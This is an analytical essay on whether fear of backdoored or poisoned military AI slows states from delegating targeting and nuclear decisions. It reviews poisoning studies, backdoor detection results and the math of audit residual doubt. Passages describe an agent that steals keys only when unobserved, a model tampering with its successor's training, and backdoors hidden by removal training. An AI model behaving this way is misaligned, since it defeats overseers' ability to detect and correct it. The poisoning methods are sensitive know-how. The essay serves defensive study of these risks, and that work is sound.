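# Could fear of hidden compromise slow states from delegating war decisions to AI?

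## What is hidden compromise, and what does it mean to delegate a war decision?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and, in some weapons, select and strike targets. An AI system has a hidden compromise when someone has changed its behaviour secretly or without authority and its owner has not found out. Fear of hidden compromise could make governments slower to delegate war decisions to AI without making war less likely, because a government that distrusts its targeting software may still go to war with the methods it had before.

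An army might buy a model that finds and labels vehicles in drone footage, not knowing that an enemy service had slipped altered pictures into the training data. In those pictures, tanks with a certain pattern painted on the hull have no label, so the model learns to find tanks but ignore any that carry the pattern. *BadDet* (2022) introduced the principle for general-purpose detectors, where a small mark near a person makes the detector miss that person. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried a related attack on pictures of military vehicles, and pointed out that an enemy could fix the mark to a real tank. Their best run fooled the detector on about half of the marked images, but only with 40% of the training set altered, and by then the model did so much worse on ordinary pictures that an owner would probably notice.

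A more skilful version would leave the owner little evidence. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes infected models that perform normally until a hidden trigger appears. Acceptance tests use vehicles without the trigger pattern, since only the attacker knows what it looks like. In the field, the model would fail to mark a tank on the screen, and operators who never saw the tank would not report the error. Misses are common anyway, so a planted one could easily pass for an ordinary mistake. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cited 2024 Pentagon figures on Maven, the US military's main targeting software. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts.

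### Integrity and how a system loses it

Information security distinguishes three properties: confidentiality, availability and integrity. If an enemy steals the detector's files, the army has lost confidentiality. If the screen goes dark, it has lost availability. The doctored detector still has both but lacks integrity, the assurance that nobody has changed how it behaves secretly or without authority. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that integrity gets the least attention of the three, partly because outages cost suppliers money at once. They also explain why it is hard to protect in AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so security tools can flag an altered line. A model learns its behaviour from data, and poisoned examples leave no obvious trace in the trained model.

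An attack on a system's integrity can be sabotage, which makes the system work worse, or subversion, which makes it serve someone else. Sabotage might make a planning model less capable or cause it to waste computing power. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage fairly easy to catch, because benchmarks and routine monitoring reveal a general decline. A subverted model can score as well as it did before, and the tank detector might find unmarked tanks as well as an uncompromised one.

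The detector's flaw is a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. A secret loyalty is a model's covert disposition to serve a particular person, company or state, and it is looser than a backdoor and potentially worse. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, distinguish the two by how much the attacker must decide in advance. A standard backdoor ties a fixed trigger to a fixed response, whereas a secret loyalty can become active under varied conditions and lead to acts the attacker never specified. A targeting model loyal to a foreign state would not need to see a painted pattern. It could skew its advice whenever that state's forces were involved, ranking a target low in one case and calling an identification doubtful in the next. Lamerton and Roger have built narrow forms of secret loyalty in small open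 models. Banerjee and Aarne, who regard the full form as the most serious long-term threat, judged that current models still lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, but thought this might change in the near future.

The main route to either result is data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that an attacker who plants a backdoor this way must control both some of the training data and some of what the model sees in use. In the tank example, the enemy must reach the training data and, perhaps years later, paint its vehicles. Other routes don't involve the training data. A supplier can add malicious code to the model itself, or an intruder can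 replace the approved model file with a doctored one.

Many military AI failures involve no tampering. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials who said analysts had used outdated information and missed signs of a school on the site. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, blamed an analyst's overlooked note and systems that did not exchange data. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, added over-reliance on AI to the reported causes, and wrote in late November that the Pentagon had not yet released its findings. These accounts differ on how much the software contributed, but none suggests tampering, and ordinary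 error is enough to explain the strike.

Hidden compromise also differs from enemy deception of a sound system. In *FlyTrap* (2025), researchers opened a patterned umbrella in front of a camera drone that was following its target. The pattern drew the drone in close enough to capture or crash it. Nobody had touched the drone's software, so an inspection for tampering would have found nothing. Vassilev and colleagues still class such tricks as integrity violations, because the attacker gets the output it wants. The narrower meaning of compromise, which excludes these tricks, is more useful to an owner deciding whether to trust a system, because better training and additional sensors can help against an umbrella but do little about an untrustworthy supplier.

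### Who might be responsible

Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the most likely attackers. States have the money, the patience and a record of operations against industrial control systems, though they risk retaliation if the victim traces the attack. Next come insiders, who already know where monitoring is weak and may work for a foreign intelligence service or act out of conviction or a grudge. Terrorist groups might also try, probably with cruder methods such as poisoning public data.

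An army has trouble guarding against its own supplier, which has legitimate access to everything. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives of AI companies, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. In 2026 the Pentagon said it feared sabotage by Anthropic, the American company whose model Claude it was using in the Iran war.

Finally, the compromise may come from a model pursuing its own aims. A model that helps to train its successor could tamper with that training to pass those aims on. This would be a loss of integrity in the full sense, because the change is secret and nobody authorised it. A model that comes out of training with unwanted aims is a borderline case, because no one has tampered with it but its owner faces much the same uncertainty about what it will do.

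### The steps of delegation

Delegation means letting a machine's output settle a military decision. It has several levels, and at the higher ones a compromised model can generally do more harm and people have less time to correct it.

Sorting intelligence is the lowest level of delegation. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, combines satellite images, radar and other reports, and Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents for it. If someone has secretly made the AI omit a fact at this stage, it removes that fact before any person can weigh it.

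Using AI to nominate targets goes further toward delegation. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. This is still decision support, because the software makes a recommendation and a person formally accepts or rejects it.

Above that level are weapons that choose when and what to strike. In submissions to the United Nations, the United States has defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The boundary is less firm than this definition implies. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) observe in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds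 a target to crash into, may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. A policy that permits the weapon therefore does not determine how much its users delegate.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders, is at the top. Warning and launch should be considered separately. A warning system doesn't launch weapons, but a leader with minutes to respond has little except its output to go on, so delegating the warning also delegates a good part of the decision.

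### When approval becomes a formality

A person can have the formal power to refuse but never use it because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms: people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or they act on wrong advice. The tank detector would exploit the first. The paper also cites earlier research in which people made more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. A well-made backdoor leaves the model accurate until the trigger appears, and months of accurate output can lead reviewers to stop checking.

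Speed adds to the problem. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The first-day rate is about one strike every 86 seconds, though each review could have taken longer because many people worked in parallel and some targets had been on lists for years. Still, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to check the intelligence. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

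But Kahn and colleagues found less automation bias among 236 cadets at the West Point military academy than among comparable members of the public in nine countries. The cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then reconsider. Kahn and colleagues also think that early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generates targeting recommendations, were probably wrong to say that reviewers had only seconds for each strike, and that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. The West Point result suggests that training helps. However, the survey took about 12 minutes and put cadets under no pressure to supply targets for a campaign, so it provides little evidence about how reviewers behave in wartime.

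An inspector with access to the records could measure delegation in practice by checking how often reviewers reject a recommendation and whether they consult anything the machine did not supply. A reviewer who never rejects a recommendation and reads only the model's summary just signs off on the machine's decision, regardless of the formal rules, and will approve false entries along with true ones.

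### The hypothesis

Fear of hidden compromise slows delegation only if four conditions are met. Leaders must suspect that a system is compromised. Checks must leave residual doubt, meaning the probability that a system is compromised after it has passed them. That doubt must outweigh the military gain from delegating. Leaders must then hold back rather than choose another available remedy.

| Condition | What would count for it | What would count against it |
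|---|---|---|
| Leaders suspect compromise | Internal reviews, budgets or orders that name tampering as a concern in its own right, apart from accuracy, law or cost | Limits on AI that officials explain, in private as in public, by error or law alone |
| Checks do not settle the doubt | Auditors with realistic access miss planted behaviour; officials still distrust a system that has passed | Tests find planted behaviour reliably, or officials treat a pass as the end of the matter |
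| The doubt outweighs the military gain | A state shelves a system that performs well, even though a rival is ahead | A state fields a system that it knows to be insecure, above all in wartime |
| Leaders hold back instead of choosing another remedy | People keep the decision even after a trusted supplier or new safeguards become available | The state changes supplier or adds monitoring, then delegates as much as before |

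The hypothesis is more demanding than it sounds because all four conditions must hold. If each condition held in 70% of the cases where the earlier ones did, all four would hold in about 24% of cases.

The last condition seems especially doubtful because states have many other remedies. Banerjee and Aarne list four: securing the infrastructure where developers build and run models, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and AI control. AI control means monitoring a model in use and blocking harmful behaviour, because its integrity may never be certain. A state can also build its own system or buy from another supplier. Some of these remedies take years, so a government that chooses them may delay delegation for a while without ever choosing to keep the decision in human hands. Such a delay would support the hypothesis less than a lasting refusal to delegate.

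Weighing doubts about a system against its benefits is also complicated, because distrusting it can get people killed. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

States' motives will be the hardest thing to establish. Armed forces rarely publish their reasons, and a government might claim tampering to punish a supplier, or cite the law when its real worry is tampering. A state's actions after it finds a suspect system are better evidence than its officials' statements. Whether leaders delegate depends on how much they trust the checks for tampering, and they may trust a poor check or doubt a good one.

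## Can a military tell whether its AI has been tampered with?

A military can rule out some kinds of tampering, such as someone replacing an approved model file, but no method can yet show that a large model is free of backdoors. The best evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Its test teams built more than 19,000 models and hid backdoors in about half of them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, says that detectors often found the backdoors in small models, but that finding them in large language models remains an unsolved problem. An audit therefore reduces doubt but doesn't remove it, and how much remains depends heavily on how likely tampering was in the first place, which nobody knows.

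### Why a model is harder to inspect than code

Weapons inspectors can often measure what they are looking for, but an AI model has no comparable physical sign of what it will do. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors used neutron signatures to tell apart two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. The missiles had the same first stage, but a treaty banned only the SS-20.

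A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Training the tank detector on poisoned pictures spreads the rule to ignore marked tanks across many weights, so a reviewer cannot find it in a single line and delete it. The same weights may also help the detector recognise ordinary tanks. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces a backdoor through a network with about 10,500 weights. The most advanced models have hundreds of billions or trillions, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Høyheim and colleagues, several of whom work at Norway's defence research establishment, also cite an argument that it is impossible to guarantee that a model has no backdoors.

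### How little tampering is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers commonly do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

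At every model size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

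Filtering the data makes the attacker's job harder, but perhaps not by enough. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that those 250,000 documents would make up only 0.00029% of the training text for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters. Their estimate assumes that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

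Adding clean data can even make an attack work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

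Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists lead the model to link German to the name Michael by providing a contrast. When every example contains both the name and the number task, the examples don't show which one goes with German, and the model tends to link German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the German influence.

The researchers saw a similar effect in a small image classifier, which is closer to a vehicle detector than a language model is. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch then fooled the classifier on those digits almost every time, but on only 9.8% of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had not poisoned. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, it fooled the classifier on 60.5% of the unpoisoned digits. An army that tested a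 supplier's data separately, found little wrong and mixed it with its own clean data could therefore strengthen a backdoor by accident. But the clean data generally had to resemble the poisoned data closely, and the experiments covered only this classifier and two small language models.

These research models resemble some military systems more than others. TrojAI's teams repeatedly backdoored image networks of the same general kind as a vehicle detector. The Pentagon's language models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and a backdoor in a military model would need to do something subtler than produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues left open whether complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Extra clean training weakened one of their backdoors, and they didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.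 But Reese and colleagues describe other research in which three of four kinds of planted behaviour survived that further training, after the attackers had poisoned 0.1% of the original data.

An attacker must also gain access to the training data. Anyone can post text on the public web, but poisoning classified drone footage would probably require an insider. Even so, Høyheim and colleagues point out that good labelled data is scarce, so armed forces may have to train on open datasets or adapt a model that someone else trained.

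### What a buyer can check

Secured infrastructure gives the firmest assurance, but only that the model in use is the one that was approved. The buyer computes a hash of the approved model, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and regularly checks that the model in use has the same hash. This works only if the attacker can't also tamper with the check, and it doesn't show that the approved model was clean. It also works poorly during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed hash to compare.

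Data provenance, the record of where training data came from and who has altered it, can reveal tampering earlier. Reese and colleagues describe how the domain names of web servers that hold parts of a public dataset sometimes expire. An attacker can buy one and supply altered files to every developer who downloads the dataset. A developer who had kept hashes of the original files would notice the change, but hashes would not reveal poisoning that was already there when the developer first collected the files. Filters can miss poisoned files too. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples got past an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked. Many buyers never see the training data, which is why TrojAI concentrated on finished models.

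Behavioural tests can reveal a broad political slant or a general loss of accuracy, but they are unlikely to find an unknown trigger by chance. If one in a million ordinary inputs contained the trigger, 10,000 random tests would have only about a 1% chance of including it. Some backdoors also stay dormant under supervision. Reese and colleagues describe AdaptiveBackdoor, a demonstration in which an AI agent misbehaved, for instance by stealing security keys, only when it inferred that nobody was effectively overseeing it. Lamerton and Roger found that outside audits can also miss narrow secret loyalties, although a check of the training data did flag poisoned examples.

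Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. This should help if one supplier is corrupt, but less if all of them trained on the same poisoned web pages.

### Searching the weights

A buyer with access to the weights can search for a backdoor, and TrojAI's teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights, usually by comparing them with the weights of models known to be clean or tampered with. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different inputs, which suggests that someone trained the model to respond to it. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, but it needs a lot of computing power and assumes that the trigger is small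 and consistent.

A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best trigger-inversion score was 0.91 in the first round on image classifiers in 2020, and 0.96 and 0.93 in two later rounds on object-detection models. One team scored only 0.71 on models that screen network traffic for cyberattacks. Two teams scored 1.00 on language models, but that test included only 12 models.

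The perfect scores fell when the evaluators ran the four top detectors on language models with weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked less reliably. The worst result was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. An unreliable trigger could still be useful in war, because an enemy that painted its pattern on every tank in a brigade would only need it to work on some of them.

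Even the good scores came under favourable conditions. For each round, the teams received sample models of the same type as the test models, labelled to show which had backdoors. An army checking a new targeting model would rarely have tampered copies to compare it with. Detectors often became too closely tuned to one round, and adapting them from images to language took a lot of work. Høyheim and colleagues' method is limited in another way, because it needs data that already contains the trigger.

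False alarms were also a persistent problem. Models can learn faulty shortcuts without any attacker, for example by linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and a detector may flag such a shortcut as a backdoor. An alarm alone is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. Repairing a model can reduce its accuracy and can't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues cite the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which training meant to remove a backdoor sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour.

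The Pentagon knows even less about systems already in use. Its advanced research agency, DARPA, writes that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", because researchers have mostly tested attacks in simulations or tidy physical settings. DARPA started a programme called SABER to build a model "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (DARPA, 2025), the test systems include a drone and a ground vehicle called RACER, and the attackers will get varying amounts of information about them. DARPA's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says there is no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in the field.

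SABER appears to have published no results so far. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported that BAE Systems had a $3.9 million contract to develop the tools and techniques. Even a successful programme would mainly show how easily an enemy could attack such systems, and would provide much less evidence about whether a particular system already contained a backdoor.

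### How much doubt remains after a pass

Suppose that 2% of the models a military might buy are compromised, and that an audit catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. These figures are illustrative, but a detector with TrojAI's score of 0.91 would achieve roughly these two audit rates if its suspicion ratings for clean and compromised models followed bell curves of equal width.

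Out of 10,000 models, 200 are compromised. The audit catches 120 of them and passes 80. It also passes 9,310 of the 9,800 clean models. A model that passes therefore has an 80 in 9,390 chance of being compromised, or about 0.85%. The audit flags 610 models, of which 120 are compromised, so about four out of five alarms are false.

In general, if *p* is the chance of compromise before the audit, *c* the share of compromised models that the audit catches and *f* the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, the residual doubt is

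*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

With the same audit, the answer depends strongly on *p*:

| Chance of compromise before the audit | Chance after a pass | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 0.85% | 20% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 30% | 15% | 84% |

In each row, a pass cuts the buyer's estimate of the chance that the model is compromised by roughly half to three-fifths, so a buyer who starts out very suspicious stays fairly suspicious. For a pass to lower that estimate from 10% to 0.85%, the audit would have to catch about 93% of compromised models instead of 60%.

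There is little evidence for choosing the starting figure. TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks, which suggests a low figure for ordinary models. But the detectors could have missed a skilled attack, and an enemy has more reason to target a military supplier than a hobbyist. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real attack in 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users bypass the model's safeguards. This shows that one person could carry out such an attack, but not how often intelligence services try it on military systems. Two officials could reasonably start from 0.1% and 10%, and after the same successful audit their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 100.

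The catch rate is uncertain too, because auditors measure it on backdoors that they or their colleagues planted. An attacker who knows how the audit works can design a backdoor to evade it. If the audit caught only 20% of such backdoors, a pass would lower the estimated chance of a backdoor only from 2% to 1.7%.

A second audit helps if it misses different backdoors from the first. With the same rates and fully independent errors, passing both would reduce the doubt from 2% to about 0.36%. If both audits miss the same backdoors, passing the second adds almost no assurance. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gains were less consistent on models held back for a final test.

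If a military fields 50 separately built models, each with a residual 0.85% chance of being compromised, and the risks are independent, there is about a 35% chance that at least one is compromised. If it instead runs 50 tools on a single commercial model, the chance of compromise stays at 0.85%, but one backdoor could affect all 50.

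## Why might doubt make a state hold back?

A state has reason to keep a decision in human hands when the expected harm from compromise outweighs the expected military gain from delegating to AI. Writers on autonomous weapons have argued that the harm could be very large, because an enemy who found one flaw might disable or take over a whole fleet. But they wrote mostly to urge caution, not to predict what states will do. A government could accept their arguments and still delegate, either because the gain is larger or because it can reduce the risk with less sacrifice than holding back would require.

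### How much harm a compromised weapon could do

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, Klincewicz (2015) starts from the best moral case for autonomous weapons, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that machines could behave better in war than soldiers, who suffer from stress and sometimes ignore the rules. To do so, a machine would have to work out which facts matter in a new situation, such as a hospital close to an enemy convoy. Philosophers call this the frame problem, and Klincewicz expects any solution to need enormously complex software. Complex programs contain more bugs, some of which intruders can use to take control. The software that made a weapon ethical would therefore also make it easier to hijack. Klincewicz concludes that states should never deploy such weapons, even if they develop them.

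Large programs contain many bugs. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Most errors probably give an intruder no way in. But Klincewicz did not directly consider machine learning, where an attacker can compromise a model by poisoning its training data, without needing a bug.

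Klincewicz also asks whether a military could protect its weapons by cutting off all communication with them. Such a weapon would be very hard for enemies to hijack, but its owner couldn't redirect it, so it would suit only stable, predictable places such as open desert or sea. Scharre adds that malware could still get in during maintenance. Cutting communications also wouldn't remove a backdoor that was in the model from the start.

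The weakest part of Klincewicz's case is its central assumption that hacked weapons would do much more harm than undisciplined soldiers, which he concedes in a note that he has not rigorously defended. Scharre gives better reasons to think so by comparing weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and picks a radar itself. A hypothetical autonomous drone could also search for and pick radars, but would carry several missiles. If the software mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, a crew firing HARMs could stop after the first mistake, but the drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

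Every other drone with that software would have the same flaw. Soldiers make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in only 11 engagements. The crews stepped in before the errors spread, and Scharre believes that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more. In a 2017 paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard adds that a shared flaw might also go unnoticed for longer, because operators are further from the weapon and interact with it less. Armed forces could use different code in different weapons, but that would make it harder for the weapons to work together.

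A shared flaw doesn't change the average number of weapons lost. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 0.85% chance of being compromised and the army loses every compromised drone. It will lose 0.85 drones on average, whether or not they share a model. If the compromises are independent, it will almost never lose more than four. If all the drones run one model, it will usually lose none, but it has a 0.85% chance of losing all 100 at once. Scharre's argument therefore depends on losing 100 drones in one battle being much more than 100 times as bad as losing one. That seems plausible, since an army can replace one drone but might lose the battle without the fleet.

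A state loses even more if the enemy can use its weapons. In *Subverting Skynet*, Maschmeyer (2022) accepts that lethal autonomous weapons promise more destructive force at lower cost, but warns that adversaries could degrade them, disable them or turn them against their makers. An army whose drones are turned against it loses them and must also fight them.

Nuclear forces face an old version of this problem, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called always/never. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never otherwise. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and Machine Learning as Risk Factors*, express this as a computer security policy, under which the system must always let authorised people detect an attack and launch a response, and never let unauthorised people launch. Hidden compromise could break either requirement, for example through a backdoor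 that hides incoming missiles or accepts a forged order. A safeguard for one requirement can also undermine the other. An extra lock that stops forged orders might stop a real one, and an enemy who compromised the lock could disarm the state.

### Weighing the gain against the doubt

Scharre takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow the advice to compare a dangerous system's potential for catastrophe with the cost of the alternative. A simple formula makes the comparison explicit. Let *B* be the military gain from delegating a decision instead of leaving it to people, and *L* the loss if a compromise strikes. Let *p* be the residual doubt about the machine, and *q* the chance that the human-run alternative is compromised, for example through a bribed officer or a doctored radio network. On average, delegating is worth *B* − *pL*, and leaving the decision to people is worth −*qL*. The state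 should therefore delegate if

*B* > (*p* − *q*)*L*.

People can be compromised too, so only the extra doubt about the machine matters. The examples below set *q* to zero, which favours holding back. All the numbers are illustrative, and *B* and *L* are in the same arbitrary units. The 0.85% is the doubt that remained in the earlier example after a model passed an audit.

| Case | *B* | *p* | *L* | Expected loss (*pL*) | Choice |
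|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise would cause a limited loss | 1 | 0.85% | 50 | 0.425 | Delegate |
| Compromise would be catastrophic | 1 | 0.85% | 10,000 | 85 | Hold back |
| Limited loss, but more doubt | 1 | 4% | 50 | 2 | Hold back |
| Limited loss, more doubt, and a rival automates | 3 | 4% | 50 | 2 | Delegate |

The highest doubt a state should tolerate is *B* divided by *L*. In the first case this is 2%, and a fairly good audit can bring doubt down to that level. In the second it is 0.01%, and passing the same audit would be enough only if the buyer had put the chance of compromise below about 1 in 4,200 before the audit. Fear of compromise should therefore hold states back mainly where one failure would be disastrous.

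In the last case, the machine is no more trustworthy than before, but staying slow has become a greater disadvantage. This pressure already exists. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, reports that China's military has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems. Even without knowing how well those models work, American commanders could reasonably conclude that they now had more to gain from automating their own staff work. But the pressure has limits. With *L* at 10,000 and *p* at 4%, the expected loss would be 400, so a rise in *B* from 1 to 3 would not change the decision.

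*L* also varies widely within a single branch of the armed forces. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends judging each use of AI in the nuclear forces separately. A model that predicts when a missile part will wear out is fairly safe, because its mistakes usually do little harm and people have time to review its advice. Using AI to warn of an attack is much more dangerous. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then reported an attack. Lin thinks that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains every signal that a real attack would produce. People had to look beyond the sensor data to find the error. Lin was writing about AI risk in general, but several of the features he looks for in a safer use also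 limit the harm from tampering. Time for human review and the ability to isolate a failed system both reduce *L*, and clear standards for judging the output make a compromise easier to notice.

The formula deliberately makes three simplifications. It assumes that every compromise causes harm, although a backdoor does none if its trigger never appears. It also uses the same *L* for machines and people, whereas Scharre's argument implies that a compromised fleet would usually do more damage than a bribed officer. Finally, it treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 100, but few governments would accept that equivalence if the larger loss meant the end of the state. The first simplification makes delegation look worse than it is, and the other two make it look better.

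The formula can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Under it, states should not delegate a nuclear launch, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment there. But AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never have given up that decision anyway. If so, they would hold back even from a machine they knew was uncompromised, and their restraint is poor evidence that they fear compromise.

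### Why leaders might delegate anyway

Leaders often have no good estimate of *p*. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, 87% of whom were serving or had served in government. Many wrote that the government cannot test AI systems independently and depends on suppliers whose claims it cannot check.

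In principle, such ignorance can favour holding back. Suppose an official thinks the chance of compromise before an audit is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. After a pass on the audit described above, the official should put the chance at about 2.2%, because the higher figure accounts for most of the average. That is just over the 2% limit in the first case, so the state should hold back.

In practice, organisations may settle on the convenient figure. Scharre recalls that after the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Fewer than 100 missions later NASA lost *Columbia*, which suggests that the engineers were closer. A gap that wide can reverse a decision. If *B* is 1 and *L* is 1,000, the expected loss is 10 by the engineers'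 figure, which is more than *B*, and 0.01 by the managers' figure, which is less. Hidden compromise is even easier to underestimate than mechanical failure, because an enemy will try to keep it from showing up in tests and exercises.

Leaders may also accept a risk they believe is too high. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050, and how high a risk society should accept. Of the 56 people who gave figures for both, 45% put the actual risk in a higher range than their own limit, and another 16% put it in the same range. Neither question was about tampering, and few respondents could have stopped anything by themselves. Still, officials can evidently be alarmed in private without the institutions they work for slowing down.

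The survey's respondents thought the main constraints on military AI were staff skills, data and the speed of purchasing, though 39% placed cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems among the top three AI threats to the United States. Respondents apparently suspected that the systems were vulnerable but did not see this as the main thing slowing their adoption. Klincewicz himself allows that governments may accept the risk of hijacking to deploy first.

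A state that takes the doubt seriously can often reduce it by giving up less than it would lose by holding back. In the third case in the table, delegating has an expected value of −1. Suppose the state could give up 0.3 to switch to a supplier it trusts more, which would reduce *p* from 4% to 0.85%. Delegating would then be worth 1 − 0.3 − 0.425, or 0.275, so the state would switch and delegate. More testing can work in the same way. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors and get their testing tools from sources independent of the systems under test.

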